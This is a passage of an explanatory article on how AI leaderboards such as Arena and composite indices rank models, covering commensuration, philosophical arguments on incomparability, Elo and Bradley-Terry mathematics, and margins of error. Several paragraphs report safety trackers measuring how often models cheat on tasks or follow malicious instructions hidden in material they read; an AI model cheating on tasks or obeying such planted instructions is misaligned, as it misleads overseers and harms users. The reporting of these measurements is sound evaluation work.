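# Leaderboards, Elo Ratings and Composite Scores: Ranking AI Models on One Scale

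## What commensuration is and how AI leaderboards do it

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, by a single score. Some leaderboards get the score by asking people to choose between two models' answers to the same question. Others average the models' results on standard tests. Buyers consult leaderboards when they pick a product, journalists report changes at the top, and developers cite their rank when they release a new model. There are many leaderboards, and they often rank different models first.

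Arena, the best-known publisher of leaderboards, runs separate ones for different kinds of work. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the board for everyday chat with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth with 1,502 (Arena, 2026). The same day, Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks models on multi-step software tasks, by 107 points. In the following week it also led Arena's board for building web pages, with 1,822 points, while an OpenAI model led the board for generating images, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a digest of the Arena boards by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

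Averages of test results also disagree. *Models*, a list kept by the research group Epoch AI, ranks an OpenAI model released on 3 September 2026 first on the group's index of general capability, with a score of 166, and an Anthropic model released on 1 September second, with 164. The release dates fit GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The programmer Simon Willison reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis puts Fable 5.1 five points ahead of Astra on its own index.

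This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because the boards collect different evidence and reduce it to scores in different ways. Social scientists call this reduction commensuration.

### Commensuration

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens defined commensuration in 1998 as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. School grades are a familiar example. Suppose one pupil writes a good essay on *Macbeth* but struggles with chemical equations, while another is good at chemistry but cannot spell. Teachers grade each piece of work, the school averages the grades, and the first pupil ranks eleventh in the class and the second twelfth. The ranking reduces the difference between their talents to a difference in average grade.

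According to Espeland and Stevens, this both simplifies comparison and discards information. An admissions officer who knows no chemistry can quickly compare the two pupils with each other and with a thousand others, because the average leaves out nearly everything the teachers knew.

Commensuration also gives power to whoever sets the common unit, because they decide which qualities enter the comparison and how much of one makes up for a lack of another. People tend to stop discussing qualities that the unit leaves out, however much they cared about them before. Because the result looks like a measurement, it is also harder to dispute than the judgment of a person in authority.

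For the same reason, Espeland and Stevens held that calling something incommensurable (refusing to let anyone express it in the common unit) has political stakes. Espeland had seen this in Arizona, where federal planners considered a dam that would have flooded the land of the Yavapai community at Fort McDowell. The planners tried to weigh the land against water supply and flood control. Many residents objected to the weighing itself, so a better price would not have resolved their objection. Espeland later studied rankings with another sociologist, Michael Sauder. *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021) discusses what that research could mean for people who have to deal with rankings.

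The Arizona case applies only partly to AI leaderboards, because no one considers a chatbot's tone of voice sacred, but its point about who sets the unit applies fully.

### Profile, rating and rank

Models can be compared by profile, rating or rank, each of which gives less information than the one before. A profile is a list of numbers for each model, (x₁, x₂, …, xₖ), with one number for each quality. A rating is a single number calculated from that list by some function, r = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ). A rank gives only the model's place in the order, which is one plus the number of models with a higher r.

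The safety company Gray Swan publishes something close to a pure profile. Its tracker, launched in December 2026, covers 17 tests of how models misbehave. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating on tasks, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon best resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, following them 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Hidden instructions matter more to a company whose software reads strangers' email, while cheating matters more to one that lets a model grade its own work.

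Turning a profile of scores into a single rating hides the individual scores. Arena's coding index combines several signals, including task completion, which Arena also ranks separately. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first on task completion with 1,346, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,338. On the combined index, Sonnet came third, 158 points behind Fable. Someone who saw only the index would not know that the two were so close on task completion, and could not work it out, because different scores can produce the same combined number. For example, a model with 90 on one test and 50 on another has the same average as a model with 70 on both. The index also excludes cost, which Arena lists alongside it. The median task cost $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet.

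Converting ratings to ranks discards the distances between models and the margins of error. On the coding index, first and second place were 107 points apart and third and fourth were two points apart, yet each pair differs by one place. On the web-development board, IT之家 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a rating of 1,822 plus or minus 15 and Claude Opus 5.5 a rating of 1,820 plus or minus 11. That is effectively a tie, but a numbered list has to place one above the other.

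A model's rank also depends on which other models are in the table. In the week to 11 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was second on Arena's text leaderboard with 1,507 points (IT之家, 2026). At the end of November it still had 1,507 points but was fifth, because three newer models, two from Google and one from Meta, had entered above it. A headline about Opus "falling" three places would have been accurate but uninformative about Opus itself.

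### The five steps of the reduction

Leaderboards come in two main kinds. A vote-based leaderboard ranks models by people's choices between two answers to the same prompt (the question or instruction a user types). A composite index combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one number, where a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For both kinds, someone chooses what counts, records it, converts the records to a common unit, combines them, and ranks the models.

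Arena is the prototype for the first family. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, and later took the name LMArena. Its founders turned it into a company in 2025 and shortened the name to Arena in January 2026. By 22 November 2026, its text board alone drew on 9,241,799 votes and ranked 427 models. The company has also expanded well beyond votes on chat. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists two rankings added in July 2026, one that takes account of factual accuracy and another that uses software trained on past votes in place of voters. It also lists an index of how safely agents behave, added in October.

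Arena's basic unit of evidence is still the battle, in which a user types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals which models wrote them. According to Contrary Research, Arena discards any vote cast after the names appear so that models can't benefit from their brands' reputations.

Unusually, Arena largely leaves the choice of what counts to the public. Users decide what to ask and what "better" means, and they don't have to explain their choice. One voter may prefer the more accurate answer and another the friendlier one, but the site records both votes the same way, as a win for the left or right answer. Most of the commensuration therefore happens in the voter's head before Arena computes anything. The voter has already combined accuracy, tone, length and tact into a single preference, using weights they probably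 couldn't state.

Arena still chooses whose votes to include and on which prompts. When Arena (2026) counts only prompts about software and IT, about a third of the votes, Gemini 4 Carbon's lead on the text board shrinks from seven points to one. In May 2026 the company began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats on its site, a tenth of which it had been interrupting and turning into battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), those conversations are longer and contain more programming and harder questions. The extra votes make the scores more precise, but they also shift the mix of prompts, so the scores now measure something slightly different.

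The remaining steps are statistical. Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model, which, according to Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)*, can use the whole record of match results to give each competitor one score. This fit does the conversion and the combination together, and sorting the scores gives the order. Scores can be meaningfully compared only within one board, and IT之家 warns its readers against comparing a score of 1,822 for web pages with one of 1,527 for chat.

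The designers of a composite index decide openly how to weigh different qualities against each other, while Arena's voters do this in private. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, publishes a very simple index called the Risk Index. *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes its six tests. One measures how usefully a model answers biology questions that could help someone make a weapon. Another measures overconfidence by comparing how sure a model claims to be on hard academic questions with how often it is right. The other four cover resistance to attempts to break a model's safeguards, false answers under pressure, deception in text-based scenarios, and harmful acts in text games. The Center averages the six results and ranks the models on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer.

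That example shows all five steps, and the fourth is odd. In a plain average, each test has a sixth of the weight, so ten points of extra help with dangerous biology are offset by ten points less overconfidence about exam questions. Someone at the Center might defend that exchange rate, but more likely nobody chose it deliberately and it resulted from the averaging. Other designers choose unequal weights or use a statistical model to set them, but any formula that produces one number implies some exchange rate.

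The earlier steps deserve as much suspicion as the weights, because tests with the same label can measure different things. Gray Swan's tracker gives Claude Opus 5.5 a 4.1% rate of cheating on tasks. On CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's own test of cheating, the same model's figure is 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Both figures could be right, because the two organisations set different tasks. An index that included "cheating" as a component would have to use one version or the other.

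Arena's newer boards for agents, models that use tools and carry out long tasks, mix the two families. Nobody votes between two answers, and there is no fixed set of tasks. People bring their own work, Arena assigns each session a model at random, and the company records how the session goes. Arena started with five signals:

- whether the user marks the task a success
- whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages
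- whether the agent fixes a mistake when the user points it out
- how quickly it recovers from a failed command
- whether it tries to use a tool that does not exist

For each signal, Arena estimates the expected outcome with a given model and subtracts the expected outcome under a baseline, usually an even mixture of all the models. It then averages these differences into a figure it calls net improvement.

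There is no natural way to say how many failed commands equal one click on an approval button, but averaging the two sets a ratio. In the last week of November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the board at 27.44%, against 19.12% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the component scores that IT之家 prints, the two models were only four points apart on tasks that users confirmed as successes, which is about the size of the margin of error, but 27 points apart on praise against complaint. Much of Fable's lead therefore comes from users speaking more warmly about its work, though it may well be the better agent.

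The agent boards also show how much scores depend on the recording step. Until 30 September 2026, the signal for handling corrections covered only what an agent did after a user had corrected it. As Arena acknowledged, a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed the rule so that getting it right the first time counts. Twelve days later it rewrote the signal for failed commands, which had excluded sessions where nothing went wrong, and noted that many models had shifted as a result. Both changes look like improvements, and Arena explained them publicly. But scores moved without any change in the models, because the company had reconsidered what a good session looks like. This is a mild example of the power Espeland and Stevens described.

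### Who wants one number

Arena's co-founder Wei-Lin Chiang (2026), in *Closing Keynote*, described the aim as a leaderboard that helps everyone find the best model for their own uses. Taken literally, that would require a separate ranking for each use. But a buyer facing 427 models will not read a profile of separate scores for each one, and every added figure gives the buyer more to weigh. IT Brew reported that xAI's Grok cheated 78% of the time on CheatBench, and reasonably asked whether businesses choosing a model need to take this into account. The answer depends on how much cheating matters relative to price, speed and skill, which a buyer with only a profile has to decide alone. A single score has those weights built in, which is most of its appeal, and the buyer may never notice that there was a choice to make.

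Journalists want one number because a change of leader is news, and a profile of separate scores rarely produces a clear leader to report on. A common scale also lets people follow progress over time. Epoch AI could report that OpenAI's GPT-4 led its capability index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model had held the lead for even a third as long. This comparison shows how competition in the industry has sped up, and nobody could have stated it so briefly from separate test results.

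A high rank gives developers publicity they didn't have to produce themselves, and a score gives a large team a target. Some publishers of rankings count on these incentives. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes its tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, iAfrica reported.

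## Whether one model can be better than another overall

Some pairs of AI models may have no overall order, although everyone who wants a single number for ranking models assumes that they do. Philosophers have argued about such comparisons for decades, usually with careers, artists or holidays as examples, and most of their arguments apply to AI models with little change.

Suppose a school can afford one AI assistant for its programming classes and homework help, and has to decide which of two hypothetical models is better. Coder writes careful software and rarely breaks working code, while Tutor is warm and explains things clearly.

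### Comparing without a common unit

Two qualities are incommensurable if no common unit measures both. Two things are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Writers often blur these ideas. Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher who wrote *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), used the words interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses "incommensurable" for things that are incomparable in this sense. Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) keeps the ideas apart, because things that lack a common unit can still be compared.

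The history of the word "incommensurability" supports Chang. The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit of length goes a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Mathematicians now measure both lengths with real numbers, so the case turned out not to be true incommensurability. But people could see that the diagonal was longer before they had real numbers to measure it.

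No obvious unit measures both careful code and clear explanation. Yet if Tutor answered half the pupils' questions wrongly, while Coder explained things tolerably well, Coder would plainly be the better choice for the school. The teachers could judge this without being able to say how much better it was. They could also refuse some trade-offs, for instance by deciding that no amount of charm makes up for dangerous advice. Philosophers call this trumping, and it lets the teachers rank models without deciding how much of one quality would make up for a lack of another.

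The gaps between leaderboard scores are supposed to mean something, not just the order. Chang compares two kinds of scale on which gaps have meaning. Some, like a yardstick, have a true zero, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. Others, like Fahrenheit, have no true zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Arena's scale also has no true zero, so a model with 1,500 points is not 50% better than a model with 1,000.

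### Better in what respect

Chang's *Introduction* (1997) to a collection of essays on incomparability argues that one thing is better than another only with respect to something, which Chang calls the covering value. Similarly, one stick can be greater than another in length and smaller in mass, but it cannot simply be greater. Even apples and oranges are easy to compare when the covering value is how well they prevent scurvy.

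In Chang's main example, a judge must give first prize in a piano competition to Anastice or Beatrice, and the covering value is musical talent. If the judge picks Anastice because she played the judge's favourite Chopin, Beatrice has good reason to complain. Delightful phrasing is part of musical talent, but it won't justify picking Anastice if Beatrice's phrasing was even more delightful.

The covering value behind a first-place ranking depends on the leaderboard. On Arena's coding index, it is roughly success at multi-step software tasks. On the text board it is harder to identify, because each voter supplies one and it can change from one battle to the next, from accuracy for a tax question to wit for a limerick. The resulting score measures how well a model's answers please the site's users on the prompts they happen to type, which is a respectable covering value. But the votes don't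 establish that the top model is best in general or best for a particular reader, though someone who sees "best" at the top of a list may take it to mean either.

Some philosophers, James Griffin among them, think that a bare notion such as "value" can serve as the covering value, because some values simply matter more than others. Chang disagrees, because which value is more important depends on what matters in the situation. An emergency doctor who works 16 hours a day instead of 20, and spends some of the difference on proper dinners, has not misjudged the two values, even though saving lives seems more important than good meals. Likewise, accuracy seems more important than tone, but a pupil who gives up in frustration gets little benefit from accurate answers.

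### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the school settles on a covering value, usefulness for its classes and homework help. The teachers try both models for a term, argue about them at length, and conclude that neither is better. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that the models are not tied, even though neither is better.

The argument needs a third model. Coder+ is identical to Coder except that it answers slightly faster. With respect to usefulness for the school:

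1. Neither Coder nor Tutor is better than the other.
2. Coder+ is better than Coder.
3. Coder+ is not better than Tutor.
4. Therefore Coder and Tutor are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. If Coder and Tutor were equally good, any improvement to Coder would make it better than Tutor. But according to premise 3, the improved Coder is not better than Tutor, so the two are not equally good.

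Premise 2 is the safest, since the two versions differ only in speed and faster is better. Premise 3 relies on a judgment most people would share, that saving a fraction of a second doesn't settle a choice between good code and good teaching. The improvement has to be small, because a version of Coder that taught as well as Tutor would clearly be better than Tutor. Critics mostly attack premise 1.

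Raz's example is a choice between two successful careers, one as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and slightly improving the legal career does not make it seem better than the musical one. Chang, who later named the argument, adds ten dollars to the clarinettist's salary instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the decision theorist Duncan Luce published an older version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

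### Why neither seems better

Donald Regan, a contributor to Chang's 1997 collection, rejects premise 1. Regan holds that for any two things, either one is better or they are equally good, and that people who compare very different things are merely unsure which is true. If so, the teachers could justifiably conclude only that they couldn't tell. Chang replies with the example of a hiring committee comparing a metaphysician and a moral philosopher. After studying all their written work and collecting outside opinions, the committee may conclude that neither has more philosophical talent, not merely that it can't tell who does. Regan's view implies that this conclusion is mistaken, however carefully the committee deliberated.

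A good part of the difficulty in comparing AI models probably comes from ignorance, because a term is a short trial and test results have margins of error. More testing would measure more exactly how well Coder codes and Tutor teaches, but it would not settle how much good teaching makes up for worse code, which is what the teachers could not decide.

Raz accepted the argument and concluded that the options are incomparable. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reached a similar conclusion in 1993. *Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022) lists her conditions: the two goods meet a standard in very different ways, neither does much better in its own way than the other does in its way, and neither way is categorically superior. Coder and Tutor meet these conditions if Tutor teaches about as well as Coder codes.

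Anderson also held that a comparison with no practical use is neither true nor false, and called the project of ranking all works of art "foolish, boring, and stultifying". Chang answered that people sometimes do need such comparisons. The school with money for one assistant needs one, but it is harder to think of anyone who needs to know which model ranks 211th on Arena's text board and which ranks 212th.

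Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. They may instead stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being on a par. Chang uses "incomparable" more strictly, only for options where none of these four relations holds.

The case for parity starts from Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. The same argument can be made about the models. If Coder were made worse at coding in small steps until it could hardly finish a line of code, it would be clearly worse than Tutor, and therefore comparable with it. The lost skill could then be restored in equally small steps. Chang thinks that a small change in a single quality cannot make comparable things incomparable. If she is right, the original Coder is also comparable with Tutor, and since it is neither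 better, worse nor equal, the two must stand in a fourth relation, parity.

Luke Elson's *Heaps and Chains* (2014) objects that "comparable" is vague. Arguments that take many small steps with a vague word are notoriously unreliable. For example, removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet removing enough of them leaves no heap. Chang's wider case does not depend on the chain alone. *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* describes it as an argument by elimination, which excludes ignorance and the other explanations until only parity is left. The argument is therefore only as strong as its objections to each of the other explanations, including vagueness, which has many supporters.

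John Broome, in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), thinks there is no determinate answer to whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive. "More impressive" and "better" are vague, as "bald" is. One standard theory says that a vague word has many possible precise meanings, called sharpenings, and that a statement using the word is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Coder is more useful for the school on sharpenings of "useful" that give more weight to coding, and Tutor is more useful on those that give more weight to teaching, so neither is definitely better. Coder+ is better than Coder on every sharpening, but not better than Tutor on every one.

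Broome once argued that vagueness in general leaves no room for parity or incomparability. The argument relied on the principle that if Tutor is definitely not better than Coder, and it is not definite that Coder is not better than Tutor, then Coder is definitely better. Elson's counterexample is a traveller who judges holiday destinations only by whether the country is large. Ireland is definitely not large and France is a borderline case, so Ireland is definitely not the better destination, while France might be. The principle implies that France is definitely better, but that would require France to be definitely large. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Broome concedes the point, though he still thinks the principle may hold in common cases and defends vagueness on other grounds. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* also defends the vagueness view, without the principle.

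Chang's main objection, in the same volume as Broome's concession, is that people can settle vague cases by decree, but not hard comparisons. If a man is borderline bald, they can agree to call him bald, and there is nothing left to find out. But if the head teacher decrees that coding counts double, the staff can still sensibly ask whether it should. Chang argues that such doubts are not just anxiety about important decisions, because they also arise when a teacher has to say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. The objection fits composite indices rather well, because people go on arguing about whether the numerical trade-offs are right after publishers have chosen and printed them.

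### What a complete ranking gets wrong

If the premises of the small-improvement argument are true, no set of scores can describe the three models correctly. If Coder has 80 points, Tutor must have exactly 80 too, because premise 1 rules out more or fewer. Coder+ then needs more than 80 to beat Coder, but this also places it above Tutor, which contradicts premise 3. The same problem arises with any other numbers, or with ranks alone. Wlodek Rabinowicz (2009) states the general result in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*. When neither of two items is better and they are not equally good, no pair of numbers can represent even their positions in an order.

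A tie within the margin of error is different, because more votes would usually help to separate the two models. The teachers may already know everything relevant about Coder and Tutor, so more evidence would not separate those two in the same way.

How badly a ranking misleads depends on which philosopher is right. If Raz or Chang is right, a list that puts Coder above Tutor is wrong about that pair. On Broome's view, the list reflects one of several acceptable ways to make "better" precise, and the publisher errs only by presenting it as the sole correct order. Only Regan's view allows a single true order, which the list might match, though nobody could be confident that it does. The case against complete rankings is therefore weaker than its supporters sometimes suggest.

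Chang has applied the argument to AI systems that make decisions for people, but not to rankings of those systems. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, Chang leads a project about the assumption, built into most AI systems, that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. In the project's recruitment example, software that finds two candidates on a par leaves the choice to the hiring committee instead of ranking them. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says engineers would obviously change these systems if they couldn't represent two options as equally good, and thinks engineers should make them represent parity too. A leaderboard could easily adopt the idea by leaving some pairs unranked.

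### Choosing without a best option

The school still has to buy something, and it can choose sensibly from a list with gaps, because a sensible choice doesn't require a best option. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal one, which no alternative is better than. With all three models on sale, none is optimal. The school can rule out Coder, because Coder+ beats it. Coder+ and Tutor are both maximal, so by Sen's standard the school can reasonably buy either.

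Chang thinks this standard is too weak, and argues in *Human in the Loop!* that a chooser shouldn't flip a coin between options on a par unless some outside consideration, such as saving time, justifies it. The chooser should instead commit to one option, and the commitment creates a new reason. If the school decides to be a place that puts teaching first, it gains a reason to buy Tutor.

Another problem with Sen's standard is that it allows a series of choices that leaves the chooser worse off. A school that starts with Coder+ could switch to Tutor next year and to Coder the year after. Neither switch is to a worse model, yet the school ends up with a slower version of the model it started with. Broome thinks that someone who does this must have made a mistake somewhere. Chang thinks that people may change direction when they face hard choices, even if they lose something by it.

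A buyer who always follows one fixed score can never go round in this way, which is a point in favour of scores. But it does not show that the score is true, because any order with Coder+ above Coder would protect the school equally well, wherever it placed Tutor. Aristotle doubted that money could measure very different goods but, as Chang notes, hinted that an agreed currency might do well enough for practical purposes. A buyer's need to choose can justify little more than using a score in the same practical way.

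### One score for one purpose

Stating the purpose of a comparison removes many hard cases. If the school wants a model only for fixing bugs, the order is Coder+, Coder, Tutor, and nobody has to put a value on warmth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that promotes liberty and an act that promotes equality. The two may not be comparable overall, but the first is clearly better at increasing liberty.

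This is the best defence of specialised leaderboards, and it mostly works. But even narrow purposes involve several qualities. A bug fix can be more or less correct, readable and quick. If one model writes tidy fixes slowly and another writes messy ones quickly, a small improvement to either may again fail to settle which is better. Separate leaderboards also don't produce an overall winner. A buyer with several purposes has a different ranking for each, and still has to compare the models' profiles.

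### Pareto dominance

Some pairs need neither a common unit nor a single purpose. One model Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every quality that matters and better on at least one. The name comes from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. In symbols, a model with scores (x₁, …, xₖ) dominates one with scores (y₁, …, yₖ) if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every i and xᵢ > yᵢ for some i. Each quality needs only an order of its own, so nobody has to say how many seconds of delay equal one bad explanation. These invented scores, on which higher is better, add an older model called Basic:

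| Model | Coding | Teaching | Speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coder | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| Coder+ | 90 | 60 | 45 |
| Tutor | 65 | 92 | 42 |
| Basic | 60 | 55 | 35 |

Four models make six pairs, and dominance settles four of them. Coder+ beats Coder, and all three newer models beat Basic. Only the comparisons of Tutor with Coder and Coder+ stay open. The school can therefore rule out Basic and Coder without discussing its values, and has to choose only between Tutor and Coder+.

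Dominance is less useful for comparing the leading commercial models. Claude Fable 5.2 beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 on Arena's coding index but costs far more per task, so neither dominates if price counts. This becomes more common as buyers care about more qualities. If a separate fair coin toss decided which model was better on each of k qualities, the chance that one model dominated the other would be 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, or one in four for three qualities and one in 512 for ten. Dominance is more common than that in practice, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

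The rule also leaves some easy choices undecided. A rival could beat Tutor by a wide margin at coding and teaching and still not dominate it if the rival were a hundredth of a second slower. Everyone at the school would choose the rival, but to justify that choice, the teachers would need at least a rough idea of how much speed is worth.

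## Strength scores computed from pairwise votes

A battle on Arena ends in a win, a loss or a tie. Counting wins is not enough to rank the models, because beating the leader is harder than beating the model in 400th place, and models don't all face the same opponents. Arena first used the Elo system, which chess organisers use to deal with the same problem.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If player 1 has rating R₁ and player 2 has rating R₂, player 1's expected score is

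E₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each expect 0.5. A player who is 400 points ahead expects 10/11, which means odds of ten to one. After each game, the rating moves by a fraction of the difference between the actual score, S₁, and the expected one:

new R₁ = R₁ + K(S₁ − E₁)

The constant K sets the size of the adjustment. With K = 32, a player earns 16 points for beating an equally rated opponent and three for beating someone rated 400 points lower. The loser's rating falls by the same amount.

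*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) used Elo ratings for its first leaderboard. Elo ratings depend on the order of the games, because each game changes the ratings used to predict the next one. Suppose two players start level, play ten games with K = 32 and win five each. If player 1 wins the first five and player 2 the last five, player 1 finishes about 50 points behind. If the order is reversed, player 1 finishes about 50 points ahead. Giving recent games more weight is useful in chess, since a player who has just won five games in a row has probably improved. It is a drawback for AI models, because a released model usually stays the same and its latest battles are no better evidence of its strength than its earliest ones.

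Arena dropped the Elo updates in December 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research organisation that then ran the site, explains that the ratings had been unstable. The team had tried to find a K that kept them steady but still let new models rise quickly, and eventually shuffled the votes into 1,000 orders and computed ratings for each. That steadied the scores but made the margins of error too wide. Updating the ratings vote by vote was also unnecessary, because Arena had every vote in one place and could analyse them all together, whereas chess ratings have to be updated as results come in from around the world. The published scores still look like Elo ratings, and many people call them that.

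### The Bradley-Terry fit

A Bradley-Terry fit predicts results with the same curve as Elo, but it calculates every strength at once from the whole record. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, set out the site's version. Each AI model i has one strength, sᵢ, and the probability that a voter prefers its answer to that of model j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

A computer then looks for the strengths that would have made the recorded votes most probable. Let y be 1 if model i won a battle and 0 if it lost. The battle contributes

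y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

which is the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual result. The sum of these terms over all battles is the log-likelihood, and the fitted strengths are the ones that make it as large as possible. A sum comes out the same in any order, so it no longer matters who won last. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, which amounts to setting y to ½.

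At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, with each tie counted as half a win. If A has won 60 of 100 battles against B and neither has met any other model, their strengths differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.405, the gap that predicts 60 wins in 100. Arena rescales these strengths to an Elo-like scale. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) gives the usual conversion as 1500 + (400/ln 10) × s, where s is a model's strength. This puts A about 70 points ahead of B.

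The 1500 is arbitrary because adding the same number to every strength changes no prediction. Someone therefore has to fix the scale by choosing one model's score. Arena set Mixtral 8x7B, an older model with freely available weights, at 1,114 points, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

Uneven sampling is a harder problem. Arena's staff decide which models face each other, and new models start with few battles. In a comparison of rating systems reported by the University of Michigan (2025), Bradley-Terry was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and could otherwise make a new model look too strong. Elo's results depended heavily on its settings. Glicko, a rating system used in competitive video gaming, tended to give the most consistent results.

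Arena's answer is to weight the battles. In the scheme of Chiang and colleagues, each battle's term in the log-likelihood is divided by P, the probability that the site would pick that pair of models:

log-likelihood = Σ (1/P) [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Each vote in a rare pairing then counts for more, and the fit is meant to estimate the scores that would result if every pair met equally often. In July 2025, Arena introduced an improved version of these weights and warned that they would widen the margins of error, because a few votes now sometimes carry a lot of weight.

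Reweighting cannot correct for pairs of models that are never compared, and Arena never compares a retired model with one released after its retirement. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* therefore overstates what reweighting can do when it states that the scores stay unbiased however the site chooses its pairs.

Arena has also added terms to the fit. When it began turning ordinary chats into battles, its staff found that voters in those battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. In May 2026 Arena added a term for each bias, so that the fit would attribute those votes to the bias rather than to the model's strength. Other terms adjust for length and formatting. Arena also discards some votes before the fit, including those of people whose voting looks arbitrary. Outsiders can check much of this because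 the company, then called LMArena, released its ranking code.

### What a gap of points means

The formula converts the gap between two Arena scores into a predicted win rate, counting a tie as half a win for each side. In the week to 18 October 2026, IT之家 listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 1,525 points, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1,507, and the tenth-placed model with 1,494.

| Gap in points | Predicted win rate of the higher model | Example |
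|---:|---:|---|
| 7 | 51.0% | First over second, late November 2026 |
| 18 | 52.6% | First over second, mid-October 2026 |
| 31 | 54.4% | First over tenth, mid-October 2026 |
| 100 | 64.0% | |
| 400 | 90.9% | |

A user who put the same hundred questions to the leader and the tenth-placed model would therefore prefer the tenth model's answer about 46 times on average. Few people would notice this difference in ordinary use. Using direct battles alone, distinguishing a 52.6% win rate from an even split would take roughly 1,400 votes, and distinguishing a 51.0% win rate would take more than 9,000.

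The size of a gap also depends on the rule for ties. In mid-November 2026, Arena's text board had Google's leading model at 1,526 points and the tenth-placed model at 1,497. Arena also computes the board without tied votes, which removes more than a fifth of the leader's votes. That version put the leader at 1,550 and tenth place at 1,514, so the gap grew from 29 points to 36. The gap grew because ties pull predicted win rates towards one half, so the same preferences look stronger without them. Both versions are valid, but a 30-point gap means something slightly different on each.

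Scores from automated judges can distort the gaps much more. Kargi and Salinas had eight language models judge battles from Arena's public data and fitted strengths to the verdicts. The resulting rankings were close to the human one, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. But the scores were off by 28 to 63 points on average, and the strong models came out too far ahead. Kargi and Salinas attribute this to the fit counting every verdict as a full win, whether the judge scored the two answers 9 and 8 or 8 and 2. When they replaced those wins with probabilities that reflected how close each verdict was, the average error fell to 17.9 points, which is still about the size of the gap between first and second place in October.

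### Margins of error and rank ranges

Each Arena score comes with a 95% confidence interval. If Arena repeatedly collected the same number of votes and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of votes would produce. In the last week of November 2026, IT之家 reported a score of 1,527 plus or minus 10 for Gemini 4 Carbon from 4,255 votes, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 plus or minus 3 from 84,109 votes. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about four times as many votes.

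Arena uses the intervals to calculate a rank spread, which is the range of ranks a model might hold. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. Two models count as tied if their spreads overlap.

On the mid-November board, the first two models both had a rank spread of 1 to 3. The third-place model had a spread of 1 to 8, and the models in seventh and eighth place could each have been anywhere from 3rd to 14th. The votes did not settle the order of most of the top ten, so reporting spreads is more honest than giving each model a single rank from 1 to 427.

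Arena also prints that number, but it sorts the table by score and its rank column has no ties, so a reader who looks only at that column still gets false precision. Chiang and colleagues used an earlier, more cautious method that gave each model only its best possible rank, so several models could share first place. They designed this to make it unlikely that any model would rank lower than it deserved, though it meant some would rank higher than they deserved.

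Sometimes the intervals do support an order. In mid-October, the bottom of the leader's interval was 1,516 and the top of the second model's was 1,515, so the two didn't quite overlap. But the intervals account only for chance variation in which votes came in, not for unrepresentative prompts or voters, or for the possibility that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the votes badly.

### The assumption of one strength

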